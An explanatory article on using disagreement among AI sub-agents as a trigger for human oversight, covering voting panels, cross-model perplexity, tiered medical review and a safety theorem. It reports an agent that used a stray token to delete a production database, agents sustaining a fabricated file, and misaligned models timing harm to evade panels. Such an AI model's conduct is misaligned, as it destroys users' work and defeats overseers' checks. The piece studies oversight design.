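# Disagreement among AI sub-agents as a trigger for human oversight

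## What disagreement is, and what an escalation signal must do

An AI system can consist of several language models. One model proposes a step, others check it, and votes or reviews determine whether the step goes ahead. In a common version of this design, the system pauses for human review whenever the models disagree. Disagreement is a practical trigger because detecting it doesn't require knowing the right answer. But models can also agree on a wrong answer, and then no person reviews it.

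An accident in late April 2026 illustrates the stakes. Jer Crane, a software developer, gave a coding agent a routine task in a staging environment, a practice copy of a system where mistakes do little harm. SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* (2026) reports that when a credential did not match, the agent searched for a fix on its own, found an access token in an unrelated file, and deleted the company's production database and its backups with one command. The deletion took nine seconds, and no person saw the command before it ran.

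Suppose the system had held the command until three other models reviewed it. One compares it with what Crane asked for, one checks what the token gives access to, and one checks whether anyone could undo the result. Each answers "approve" or "reject". If all three approve, the command runs, and if all three reject, the system blocks it. If they split, Crane gets a message and decides.

Each of the three reviewers is a *sub-agent*, meaning one model, or one instance of a model with its own role, inside a larger system. Three copies of the same model with different instructions count as three sub-agents, although copies tend to make the same mistakes. A *panel* is a set of sub-agents that judge the same question or proposed action. *Escalation* means handing the decision to a human instead of letting the system act.

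Outcomes depend on the rule for acting on reviews as well as on the reviews themselves. *Who May Overrule the Agent?* (2026) examines the smallest case, in which one model proposes and a second reviews. It points out that the same recommendation can lead to different results depending on whether the reviewer may only advise, may reject on stated grounds, or may replace the decision. In the medical system that Kim, Jeong and colleagues describe in *Tiered Agentic Oversight* (2025), a flag from any one sub-agent is enough to start moving a case up to the next tier, though the sub-agents in that tier can send it back.

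Panels of this kind are still more common in research than in business. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) consulted companies in mid-2026 for *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government. They found few that deliberately connected several agents, with coding tools as the main exception.

### Measuring disagreement

The simplest measure of disagreement is a vote. Five sub-agents can vote 5–0, 4–1 or 3–2, and someone has to decide which of these count as disagreement. In *Knowing When to Escalate*, Wawer and Chudziak (2026) counted a panel of five content moderators as agreeing when at least four gave the same verdict, so a 4–1 vote was treated as agreement. The *vote margin* is the difference in votes between the two sides, and a small margin means strong disagreement.

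*Vote entropy* condenses the split into one number. If v(y) of the C sub-agents choose answer y, then, in the notation of *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025),

H = −Σ (v(y)/C) · log(v(y)/C),

where the sum runs over all the answers that got a vote. With logarithms to base 2, a 5–0 vote scores 0, a 4–1 vote about 0.72 and a 3–2 vote about 0.97. For a plain yes-or-no question this ranks cases exactly as the margin does. It becomes more useful when the sub-agents can choose among many answers.

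Votes don't show the sub-agents' reasons, so Wawer and Chudziak also compare their written justifications. Software converts each justification into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the average similarity over all ten pairs measures how much the five sub-agents' arguments resemble one another. Sub-agents may cast the same vote for unrelated reasons, or cite the same considerations and vote differently.

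The last measure uses a second model's probabilities, rather than a vote, to check the first model's answer. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, or piece of a word, so the second model can process the answer and show how probable each piece is by its own estimate. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) gives the example of a model that confidently dates the American entry into the Second World War to 1942. A second model, from a different developer, assigns "1942" a low probability, which flags the answer as a likely error. The check takes little compute because the second model doesn't have to generate any text.

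Researchers used disagreement to decide when to ask for human input long before they had AI agents to supervise. In query by committee, several variants of a classifier label a new example, and a person supplies the correct label only if the variants disagree. Argamon-Engelson and Dagan (2011), in *Committee-Based Sample Selection for Probabilistic Classifiers*, used this method to train a part-of-speech tagger and considerably reduced the amount of human labelling needed.

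They also mention a coin that lands heads 55% of the time. A well-trained classifier predicts heads on every flip and is wrong on 45% of them. A committee of such classifiers would never disagree. So disagreement measures how far training leaves the models free to give different answers, not the chance that an answer is wrong. Disagreement and error often occur together, and the case for escalating on disagreement depends on how often they do.

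### Four cases and two rates

Once it has a cut-off, any of these measures sorts proposed actions into two groups, each containing both acceptable and bad actions, which makes four cases. The table illustrates them with invented numbers. A system proposes 10,000 actions, 20 of which would do harm. The panel splits on 60% of the harmful actions and 15% of the harmless ones, and unanimously approves the rest.

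| | Acceptable action | Bad action |
|---|---|---|
| Panel disagrees, human decides | 1,497 (false alarms) | 12 (catches) |
| Panel agrees, action runs | 8,483 (correctly left alone) | 8 (unanimous errors) |

The *catch rate* is the share of bad actions that the signal sends to a human: here 12 of 20, or 60%. The *false alarm rate* is the share of acceptable actions that it sends to a human: here 1,497 of 9,980, or 15%. A *unanimous error* is a wrong or harmful decision on which every sub-agent agrees, so that disagreement cannot flag it. (A panel can also be unanimous in rejecting a perfectly good action. That wastes work, but it does not delete a database.)

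Agents sometimes all make the same error. Reid and colleagues describe an episode from the AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share files and a group chat. In mid-2025, one model invented a contact list of 93 people. A second model, which the first had asked to find the list, created an empty file with a suitable name, and every agent that later came across the file treated it as proof that the list was real. Four agents spent four days searching for the list while humans repeatedly told them it did not exist. A vote among these agents would probably not have raised an alarm.

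*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports a more controlled case. On each of 12 sampled errors in grading long written answers, most of them about formality, five AI judges all gave the same verdict, which contradicted the human label. One possible explanation is that the human raters were themselves divided on some of these items, in which case calling those items errors is too strong.

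In the invented example, the human gets 1,509 cases, of which 12 (0.8%) are harmful. Eight harmful actions go through unreviewed. This is a poor result for a signal that fires four times as often on harmful actions as on harmless ones, and it is due to the low base rate, the share of harmful actions among all actions. Harmless actions outnumber harmful ones by 499 to 1 before the panel votes, and still by about 125 to 1 among the cases that reach the human.

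In general, if b is the base rate, c the catch rate and f the false alarm rate, the harmful share of what the human sees is

bc / (bc + (1 − b)f).

When b is very small, the harmful share depends mostly on f. In the example, a perfect catch rate would raise the harmful share from 0.8% to only 1.3%, while cutting the false alarm rate from 15% to 1%, with the catch rate still at 60%, would raise it to about 11%. But neither a lower false alarm rate nor a more attentive human would help with the eight actions in the bottom right cell. Only a higher catch rate would, and a panel can raise its catch rate only by disagreeing about actions it now approves.

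Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives false-alarm and miss rates for a reviewer in actual use, although the reviewer is a single model and not a panel. It checks the riskier commands of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, before they run. A fast first pass wrongly flagged 8.5% of ordinary commands and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. A slower second look at the flagged commands reduced the false alarms to 0.4% of 10,000 commands, but the two passes together missed 17% of 52 dangerous ones. A signal with these final rates would send the human in the invented example about 57 cases, some 17 of them harmful, and a person could review that many properly.

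Besides being based on a small sample, the 17% figure excludes dangerous commands that nobody noticed, because the 52 commands came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards. Any measured catch rate has this problem to some degree, and it is most serious for unanimous errors.

The signal also has to leave the human able to judge. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the permission prompts they get. In the company's study of 1,053 paid testers, the vendor running the sessions replaced one prompt with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) stopped it. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. At the overall rate of 13.6%, the human in the invented example would refuse fewer than two of the 12 harmful actions that reach them.

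That is probably too pessimistic for a panel that escalates only disputed actions. The testers were working in code that was not their own, and they also got prompts about routine commands. The same article notes that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval but 3% of single permission requests, so people do push back on some kinds of question. Judging by the numbers, though, a false alarm probably does more harm than wasting the minute it takes to read, because a long run of them makes the human less likely to notice the case that matters. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes how users approve by reflex if they get too many prompts, while irreversible damage gets through if they get too few.

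### Error, value conflict and harm

"Bad action" has so far covered several things that a split vote cannot tell apart.

Some disagreements come from factual error. The sub-agents differ on a question that has an answer, such as a date, a sum or the owner of a file, and more information would settle it. A human who gets such a case can look up the answer.

Sub-agents can also disagree because they weigh values differently. One comment that Wawer and Chudziak gave their panel accused an unnamed group of "destroying everything we built". Sub-agents told to weigh harm and community norms voted to remove it, while those told to weigh free expression and the law voted to keep it. Both groups had identified much the same features of the text. More facts may not settle a dispute like this, and a human who decides it is making a policy choice. This case may not be purely a conflict of values, though,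 since it might have helped to know who "these people" were. *Stop Reducing Responsibility in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems to Local Alignment* (2025) similarly distinguishes subjective conflicts, over interpretations and ethical values, from objective ones, over knowledge and goals. *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient* (2026) adds that a vote alone does not show whether the sub-agents misread the case or weighed the same considerations differently.

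An agent can also take a harmful action that involves no mistaken belief or contested value. Anthropic lists four ways a coding agent comes to do something dangerous. It may understand the user's goal but go further than the user allowed, for instance by using a credential it happened to find. It may misjudge how far the effects of its action reach, which is the only one of the four that is plainly a factual error. It may follow instructions that somebody planted in a file or web page. Or the model may be misaligned, meaning that it pursues a goal of its own.

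A panel may not help with the first. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewing model recognised the danger but misjudged what the user had consented to. For example, a user said "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes), and the reviewer took this as permission to overwrite the project's history. More reviewers with the same instructions might well read the phrase the same way. As for misalignment, the models on the panel could be misaligned too.

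Most measurements concern factual error because answer keys exist for it. Gorbett and Jana tested their signal on exam questions, trivia and school arithmetic. Wawer and Chudziak studied contested judgements, but they scored their panel on how well it predicted disagreement among human annotators, not on how well it detected harm. Anthropic tuned its reviewer to catch overreach and honest mistakes because it had examples of those. A high catch rate for wrong answers carries over to harmful actions only if harmful actions divide a panel as hard questions do, which requires separate evidence.

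### The main views

Gorbett and Jana, among others, argue that disagreement is a good trigger because a second model can expose errors that the first model's confidence conceals. Reid and colleagues worry that agreement hides the worst failures, since models that share training or tend to defer to one another can settle on the same false conclusion. Wawer and Chudziak argue that the kind of disagreement matters more than the amount, and that a system should call a human above all when its sub-agents give similar reasons but reach different verdicts. A fourth view is that expected harm should trigger escalation, whether or not any sub-agent dissents. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) supports this view by treating escalation as a trade-off between the cost of an error and the cost of a review.

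## The case for: models that err separately expose each other's errors

A good model gets most questions right, and its errors tend to have particular causes, such as a gap in its training data or a slip in a calculation. If other people build a second good model from different data, it will also make errors, but mostly on different questions. So when one model is wrong, the other will usually contradict it, which makes their disagreement a useful sign of error.

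If the models' errors really were separate, comparing their answers would catch most of them. Suppose each model is wrong on 10% of yes-or-no questions, independently of the others. When one model is wrong, a second is right 90% of the time, so comparing the two catches 90% of the first model's errors. A third model raises this to 99%, because an error is missed only if both of the others make it too. The false alarm rate, meaning the share of the first model's correct answers that are flagged, is 10% with two models and 19% with three. The catch rate is higher still for questions with many possible answers, since two models that are both wrong will often give different answers.

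*Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) describes a real case in which disagreement between models exposed an error. During a software migration, a model had translated one unit of an application wrongly, and the translation had passed the checks. The developers discovered the error when they tried another model to save money and the two models disagreed on that unit. The paper treats disagreement as strong evidence that the outputs need review, though both may be acceptable, and agreement as only weak evidence of correctness, because models share training data and default habits.

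### When disagreement equals the error rate

The clearest mathematical support for the argument comes from work on image classifiers that predates today's AI agents. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained the same network twice on the same pictures, changing only random details such as the order of the pictures, and compared the answers on new pictures. If each network is wrong on a fraction e of the new pictures, the disagreement rate could be anywhere from 0 (identical errors) to 2e (no errors in common). In practice it was close to e. In one set of tests with ten kinds of object, networks that differed only in the order of their training data were wrong on 33.5% of pictures and disagreed on 30.2%. For networks with separate training data and different starting points, the figures were 33.6% and 34.8%.

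Under the *generalization disagreement equality*, two members of an ensemble disagree as often as a single member is wrong. Jiang and colleagues proved that this holds, on average over training runs, whenever the ensemble is calibrated, meaning that the share of members giving an answer matches how often that answer is right. For example, if 80% of the members say yes to each question in some group, yes must be right for 80% of those questions.

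Take that group and draw two members at random. The chance that one says yes and the other says no is

2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32.

Now draw one member and compare it with the truth. On the 80% of questions where the answer is yes, it is wrong 20% of the time. On the other 20%, it is wrong 80% of the time. Its error rate is

0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32.

The two sums match because, in a calibrated ensemble, the correct answer is distributed like one more member's vote. The match holds for any other share, and so for all the groups together. Without calibration the sums can differ, as in the coin-flip committee mentioned earlier, which never disagrees but is wrong 45% of the time.

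The equality between disagreement rate and error rate gives a developer with plenty of data and no labels an easy way to estimate how often a model is wrong. It is less helpful for finding *which* answers are wrong. When two models disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one is wrong, and if they are equally accurate, each is wrong in half of the disagreements. So if the disagreement rate equals the error rate, disagreements expose only half of each model's errors, and both models make the other half. At an error rate of 10%, independent models would disagree on 18% of yes-or-no questions, which would expose 90% of each model's errors. Models for which the equality holds disagree on 10%, which exposes 50%. (With more than two possible answers, disagreements expose at least half.) The equality is therefore a sign that such networks share many errors, which reduces their effective number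 of votes, the number of independent judges who would provide as much information.

*A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (Kirsch and Gal, 2022) raised a different objection. Kirsch and Gal rewrote the proof in a few lines and argued that this kind of calibration is such a strong assumption that the equality follows almost immediately. Checking the assumption on new data requires labels, and anyone who has labels can measure the error rate directly. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but suggest that developers may be able to assume calibration holds on data like the training data.

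Kirsch and Gal tested that too. They trained 25 networks on one collection of pictures and measured calibration on new pictures from the same collection and on a set that mixed in pictures from elsewhere. On both sets, calibration got worse as disagreement rose, and it was worse overall on the mixed set. The guarantee is therefore weakest on the disputed cases, which are the ones an escalation signal is meant to find.

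Even so, the error rate in the same experiment rose almost linearly with disagreement, including where the theory no longer explained why. This is the more useful result for escalation, because a system that decides which cases to send to a human needs disputed cases to contain more errors than undisputed ones, but doesn't need disagreement to equal the error rate.

### Disagreement between language models

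The image networks were near-copies of one another, whereas a panel of language models can combine products of different companies. This should help if different training leads to different errors. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) offers some evidence that the source of the models matters. The researchers first tried to get varied judgements by prompting models to imitate individual experts, using the experts' writing, including their doctoral dissertations, but the imitations gave much the same answers. Models from different providers varied far more than models from the same provider. A developer who builds a panel by giving one model several roles may therefore get less variety than expected.

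In the same project, GPT 5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each labelled 825 utterances that experts had already labelled. Their majority vote became less accurate as disagreement among them rose. A panel of AI code reviewers was also less accurate on split votes.

Some of these difficult cases may not have a clear answer. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 13 models with human annotators across several studies. In the more reliable studies, the models' average agreement with a human whose label they had not seen was about 0.89 on clear texts and 0.66 on texts that divided the human annotators. The models also disagreed with each other much more on the divisive texts. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to come from ambiguity in the text or the instructions rather than from a fault in any one model. Whether such a case counts as a false alarm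 depends on the job. A content moderation team may want to decide ambiguous posts itself, but a programmer looking for a bug gains little from learning that a comment can be read in two ways.

Gorbett and Jana provide the most detailed measurements. In their set-up an answering model writes an answer and a checking model reads it. *Cross-model perplexity* measures how surprising the checking model finds the answer. If the answer has T pieces, and p(t) is the probability that the checking model gives to piece t after reading the question and the earlier pieces, then

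perplexity = exp( −(1/T) · Σ log p(t) ).

Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean (a kind of average) of the probabilities the checking model assigns to each piece of an answer. If an answer has two pieces with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.02, the geometric mean is 0.1 and the perplexity is 10. If the checking model had been certain of both pieces, the perplexity would be 1.

*Cross-model entropy* is computed from the same reading of the answer but ignores which piece the answering model chose at each position. It measures how widely the checking model spreads its probability over all possible next pieces, −Σ p log p, and averages this over the positions. Perplexity can be high while entropy is low. For example, if the checking model puts nearly all its probability on 1941 as the year the United States entered the war, an answer of "1942" gives high perplexity at that position, but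 entropy there is low. Strictly speaking, only perplexity measures disagreement, since entropy measures the checking model's own uncertainty about the question.

The tests used seven small open models (270 million to 8 billion parameters) on up to 2,000 questions per benchmark. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, and GSM8K is a set of school arithmetic problems. TriviaQA is a trivia quiz, which the models took both with and without a relevant passage. For comparison, Gorbett and Jana computed the answering model's own entropy, a standard measure of its uncertainty.

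The table gives each signal's AUROC, averaged over all pairs of models. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen right one. A useless signal scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.

| Benchmark | Answering model's own entropy | Cross-model perplexity | Cross-model entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.595 | 0.727 | 0.625 |
| TriviaQA, with passage | 0.732 | 0.656 | 0.743 |
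| TriviaQA, without passage | 0.779 | 0.750 | 0.738 |
| GSM8K | 0.584 | 0.623 | 0.621 |

On exam questions, the checking model helps a good deal. If the warning scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, its AUROC of 0.727 means that it catches about 43% of wrong answers when 15% of right answers are falsely flagged. The answering model's own entropy catches about 24% at the same false alarm rate. The gain on arithmetic is small. On trivia without a passage, the answering model's own uncertainty is the best of these signals, so a second model adds nothing on average.

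The exam results also show that the gain comes from errors that only the answering model makes. For one pair of models, perplexity was 154 times as high when only the answering model was wrong as when both were right, while the answering model's own entropy hardly changed. There was no such spike when both models were wrong.

Two cruder checks are closer to what a panel does. The first asks the checking model whether the answer is correct. This worked barely better than chance on three of the benchmarks, with an AUROC of 0.518 on MMLU, and reached 0.603 on arithmetic. The second has the checking model answer the question itself and compares the two answers. It takes more computing time, but on model pairs whose accuracy differed by more than five percentage points it scored 0.756 on MMLU and 0.898 on arithmetic. The difference suggests that reviewers should work out their own answer before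 they see the proposed one, although today's leading models are far larger than those tested and are probably better at judging an answer they are shown.

These scores may owe a lot to stronger models correcting weaker ones. In every pair, the checking model was at least as accurate as the answering model, and often far more so. On arithmetic, for example, a version of Qwen that solved 90% of the problems checked a small version of Llama that solved 37%. Checking answers against a model that is right 90% of the time is almost as good as checking them against an answer key, whether or not the two models err for different reasons.

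Gorbett and Jana found evidence against this reading on MMLU, where the size of the accuracy gap made no detectable difference. The best score there, 0.896, came from two models of the same size but from different developers, with accuracies of 56% and 72%. On trivia with a passage, though, larger gaps gave better results. In all five comparisons where the two models' accuracies were within three percentage points of each other, the answering model's own entropy beat cross-model perplexity. In the most extreme case, a pair on TriviaQA, perplexity scored 0.42, worse than chance, while the answering model's own entropy scored 0.85. Gorbett and Jana attribute such failures to gaps in knowledge that the two models share. Five comparisons between small models can't settle the matter, but a panel of equally good sub-agents is more like these pairs than like a strong model checking a weak one.

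### Asking one model several times

A developer with only one model can still find disagreement by asking it the same question several times with some randomness in the answers. Differences in wording can look like disagreement, though. "1941" and "in December 1941", for example, don't conflict. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) therefore measured uncertainty over meanings, using software to group answers that mean the same thing and then computing the entropy of the groups, as vote entropy does for a panel. If four of five answers share a meaning and the fifth differs, the entropy is the same as for a 4–1 vote.

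*Semantic entropy* is meant to catch confabulations, which are wrong, arbitrary answers that are likely to change if the model tries again. Disagreement within one model can be a strong sign of such errors. *NoisyCoconut* (2026) compared several reasoning paths from the same model, using five models and three benchmarks. The error rate was typically between 40% and 70% when few of the paths agreed and generally below 15% when all of them did, which still leaves a fair number of unanimous errors.

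*Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) points out that repetition can't expose an error the model makes every time. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested repetition on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, by drawing five answers to each question. Semantic entropy averaged 0.115 for wrong answers and 0.060 for right ones. Wrong answers therefore varied slightly more, but entropy separated them from right ones with an AUROC of only 0.58, where 0.5 is chance. A model that has learned the myth that people use 10% of their brains will probably repeat it in all five answers.

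A second model should fill that gap. Gorbett and Jana compared the two approaches, sampling ten answers per question to measure semantic entropy. On trivia without a passage, semantic entropy did better than cross-model perplexity (0.804 against 0.761), but on exam questions it did much worse (0.611 against 0.749). One plausible explanation is that a small model's wrong trivia answers are often guesses that vary between samples, while its wrong exam answers are more often consistent. Both methods may miss common misconceptions, however, because the second model was probably trained on the same myths.

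### Review inside an agent

In a proposal called *internal independent review*, a language model agent gets a second opinion on its plan before it acts. A fresh instance of a language model answers scripted questions about the plan, such as how it could fail to reach its goals and what its worst side effect might be. Further instances estimate how likely each bad outcome is, and ordinary code averages their estimates. If the possible consequences pass set thresholds for severity and likelihood, the agent revises the plan or asks a human. More important decisions can get a longer review.

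The reviewers are fresh instances that see only the plan. Over a long chain of reasoning, an agent may adopt a bad goal or pick up instructions planted in a web page. The reviewers have seen neither that reasoning nor the web page, so their errors should be at least partly separate from the agent's, even if they are all the same model. A harmful plan would have to get past every reviewer. Using several different models also makes it harder for them to collude against the user.

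This independence is limited because two instances of the same model have the same blind spots, and the plan may contain wording that sways the reviewer. Developers will also be tempted to loosen a review that is expensive and blocks too many plans. The proposal therefore treats review as one safeguard among several and does not assume it makes an agent safe to run unsupervised. It is a design argument and includes no test results. Although it relies on second opinions, it alerts a human based on predicted harm, so the human also hears about a plan that every reviewer considers dangerous.

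Tiered Agentic Oversight, the medical system by Kim and colleagues, has been tested. One model decides which kinds of expertise a case needs, and another assigns agents with that expertise to three tiers, modelled on nurses, physicians and specialists. The lowest tier has at most three agents, the middle tier two and the top tier one. Each agent reports a risk level, a confidence score, its reasoning and a yes-or-no flag for escalation. Either a single raised flag or a joint decision by the tier can start an escalation, which the next tier can refuse.

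This rule does not mention disagreement, although disagreement can influence the joint decision. In effect, the rule is still a very sensitive disagreement detector, because any split over whether to escalate triggers it. It also triggers when all the agents are worried.

Kim and colleagues compared the tiered system with several alternatives, all running on Gemini 2.5 Pro. On medical prompts written to provoke unsafe or false replies, the tiered system responded appropriately 64.6% of the time, compared with 60.6% for a debate among five agents, 54.4% for a majority vote of five agents, and 48.5% for a single model with a plain prompt. On ethical dilemmas in medical triage, the tiered system scored 62.0%, the best alternative 57.1%, the majority vote 54.1%, and the single model 53.2%. The tiered system's lead over debate on the provocative prompts is uncertain, since the reported spread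 was 3.8 points for the tiered system and 2.6 for debate, but its lead over voting is clearer.

In other experiments, on a test of how models handle harmful medical requests, removing all three agents in the lowest tier hurt the score most, and removing the single top agent hurt it least. Putting the strongest models in the lowest tier worked nearly as well as using them in every tier. These results make sense because, under the escalation rule, a case that nobody flags in the lowest tier never reaches a better reviewer.

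In a small study, six doctors judged 20 triage cases and then reviewed how the system had handled them. Feedback from doctors raised the system's accuracy from 40% to 60%, a difference of four cases if the percentages refer to all 20. The doctors agreed moderately on how necessary human oversight had been (0.61 on a scale where 1 is full agreement), but not at all on how well the system had identified the main safety risks (−0.10). With so little agreement among experts, the correct set of escalations is hard to determine.

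Surprisingly, requests for human help tended to come from agents with higher confidence. Agents with confidence above about 0.90 had mostly rated the case as high or critical risk. So this system often calls a human because its agents are sure that a case is dangerous. Its good scores support layered review, but they are only indirect evidence for using disagreement as the trigger.

### Honest errors and deliberate ones

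Across these experiments, disagreement predicts error on average, at least on questions of fact and reasoning that the models were trying to answer correctly. Researchers have tested deliberate misbehaviour much less. In the closest experiment, Kim and colleagues told some agents to rate risks as low, justify doing too little and resist escalation. Safety scores fell as the share of these agents grew, though the tiered system held up better than two other medical multi-agent systems.

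Those agents were following a simple instruction to play down risk. A misaligned model could be more selective, behaving well in most cases and acting harmfully only when the other sub-agents were likely to approve. Its errors would then be concentrated where disagreement is rarest.

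## Proofs that asking a human on disagreement can be safe, and what they assume

A misaligned model can get past an ordinary vote by misbehaving only when the other reviewers are likely to approve. This would be harder if one objection could stop an action and some member of the group always judged as the human would. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) proves a theorem based on this idea. The group members are hypotheses inside a single learning program, not language models, and the program asks a human when the hypotheses disagree.

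The program learns by imitating a person, called the *demonstrator*. Earlier theory assumed that the world restarts after each attempt, as it does for a simulated car that crashes and reappears. Cohen and colleagues wanted a guarantee for a world that never restarts, where one mistake can be permanent.

### How the program decides when to ask

The program starts with a list of hypotheses about the demonstrator. Each hypothesis is a rule that gives a probability for every available action in every situation, and each has a starting weight, called its *prior*. Whenever the demonstrator acts, the program multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability it gave to the chosen action, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. The new weight is called the *posterior*, and it shrinks quickly for hypotheses that predict the demonstrator badly.

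Before each action, the program ranks the hypotheses by posterior weight and keeps the one in place n if

w(n) ≥ α · (w(1) + … + w(n)),

where w(1) is the largest weight and α is a number between 0 and 1 that the developer chooses. A smaller α keeps more hypotheses and makes the program more cautious.

For each action, the program then finds the lowest probability that any retained hypothesis assigns to it, and takes the action with that probability. When the hypotheses disagree, these lowest probabilities add up to less than 1. The remainder, θ, is the probability that the program asks the demonstrator to pick the action.

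Suppose a program imitates a developer tidying up a server, and it can delete or keep each item. It has three hypotheses, A, B and C, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and C is true. With α = 0.01, the program retains all three.

| | A | B | C (true) | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary folder: delete | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Temporary folder: keep | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Live database: delete | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0 | 0 |
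| Live database: keep | 0.01 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.01 |

With the temporary folder, the program deletes with probability 0.6, keeps with probability 0.1, and asks a human with probability 0.3. With the live database, it keeps the database with probability 0.01 and asks with probability 0.99, so it never deletes it without asking. A program that followed the weighted average of the hypotheses would delete the database with probability 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.98 = 0.789.

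The developer answers "keep", and the weights of A, B and C change to about 2%, 3% and 95%. A second such answer pushes A and B below the cut-off. The program then follows C alone and no longer asks.

### Why it works, and how strong the bounds are

The probability that the program chooses an action by itself is never higher than the lowest probability on the list. So while C is retained, a harmful action that the developer would never take has probability 0, however much weight A and B have. This holds whether A and B are mistakes or products of deception, so the result covers misaligned action as well as error.

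The guarantee is looser for actions that the developer sometimes takes. The program deletes the temporary folder by itself with probability 0.6. It asks with probability 0.3, and the developer then chooses deletion with probability 0.6. The total probability of deletion is 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.78, compared with 0.6 if the developer had decided alone. A program that asks with probability θ can make an action up to 1 + θ times as likely as the demonstrator would. These factors multiply over a long run, so safety depends on how often the program asks.

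Cohen and colleagues therefore first prove a limit on asking:

E[ Σ θ(t)³ ] ≤ (K/α³) · (24/w + 12).

Here θ(t) is the probability of asking at step t, the sum runs over infinitely many steps, E is the average over possible runs, K is the number of available actions, and w is the prior weight of the true hypothesis. The sum can be finite only if its terms shrink towards zero, so the program asks less and less often, though it may never stop entirely.

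They also prove that the true hypothesis stays on the retained list at every step with probability at least 1 − α/w. In the example, this lower bound is 1 − 0.01/0.2, or 95%.

The last bound concerns a bad event that could happen within the first t steps. Let p be its probability if the demonstrator took every action. Let q be the probability that it happens with the program in charge while the true hypothesis stays on the list throughout. If s stands for the right-hand side of the limit on asking, then

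q ≤ t²s / [ log( t²s / (27p) ) − 3 log log( 1 + t^(2/3) s^(1/3) / (3p^(1/3)) ) ]³.

As p approaches zero, so does the limit on q, but extremely slowly, because p appears only inside logarithms. In the example, s is 264 million. Over 1,000 steps, the limit on q drops below 1 only if p is smaller than about 10^(−27,860), assuming natural logarithms. The formula therefore gives no useful limit for events that are merely very rare, such as one-in-a-billion accidents. In practice, the theorem protects only against things the demonstrator would never do, and even then the 5% chance that the true hypothesis drops off the list must be added.

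The program can do much better than its bounds guarantee. Cohen and colleagues simulated a travel agency employee who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients, any of whom may quit if they dislike the recommendations. The program had about half a million hypotheses and a very cautious α of 10^(−14). In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked about 487 times per run, and no client quit. If all the hypotheses start with equal weight, the theorem's limit for this case is around 10^50, far more than the number of steps. However, Cohen and colleagues deliberately included the true hypothesis among those the program considered.

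### What the proof requires

The list must contain the true hypothesis. In principle it could include every computer program that runs within some time limit, but no program on the list is likely to match a real person exactly. Cohen and colleagues concede that this assumption is often unrealistic. They suggest, but do not prove, that a close approximation might be enough. The developer must also set α well below the prior weight of the true hypothesis without knowing that weight.

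Computation is another obstacle. A time limit on the hypotheses makes the method computable, but the program still has to track the weight of every rule that might describe the person. That was feasible for the restaurant clients because the weights split into 12 separate features. Nobody knows how to track these weights for a developer's judgement about what is safe to run.

The human demonstrator's answers set the standard of safety, so the program copies their mistakes too. The bound on bad events also assumes that the demonstrator behaves the same way however often the program has asked, but real reviewers may not. In Anthropic's study of permission prompts, testers became less likely to stop a dangerous command as they saw more prompts. The theorem's demonstrator chooses an action, though, which probably takes more thought than clicking "approve" on somebody else's.

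Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, show that proofs of this kind need strong assumptions. If the human's policy can be arbitrarily complicated, then in the worst case a program must either keep asking at a steady rate or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the human would always avoid one. They also prove that a program can make both its rate of asking and the extra risk of catastrophe approach zero as the time horizon grows, provided that the policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn and that what is safe in one situation is usually safe in similar ones. This proof doesn't rely on Bayesian inference.

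### Could deceptive hypotheses outweigh the true one?

Cohen also presented the result on the AI safety forums LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. His post, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (michaelcohen, 2021), applies it to the danger that training selects a model with a goal of its own. A list of all short programs would include some that simulate a scheming agent. Such an agent would predict the demonstrator perfectly until a good moment arrived, then assign a high probability to a harmful action so that the learner might take it.

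The alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a hard case in the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. It has N hypotheses, only one of them true, and N dangerous decisions. On one decision, all the false hypotheses recommend the same catastrophic action. On each of the others, a single false hypothesis recommends something other than the right action. The program can't tell these decisions apart, so it has to ask the human N times. The number of questions grows in proportion to 1/w, where w is the prior weight on the true hypothesis, and Christiano thought w might be smaller than 2^(−10^14) for a realistic model of a human.

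Cohen accepted the arithmetic and said his own bound was worse, but he considered the case far-fetched. He expected most false hypotheses to mispredict ordinary behaviour and soon lose their weight. The deceptive ones, he thought, would tend to strike at the same few high-stakes moments, so one question would expose many of them. Christiano replied that a competent schemer would avoid any moment when the others were bound to trigger a question. Cohen answered that spreading out would help the schemers as a group, by using up the human's patience, but would not benefit any individual schemer.

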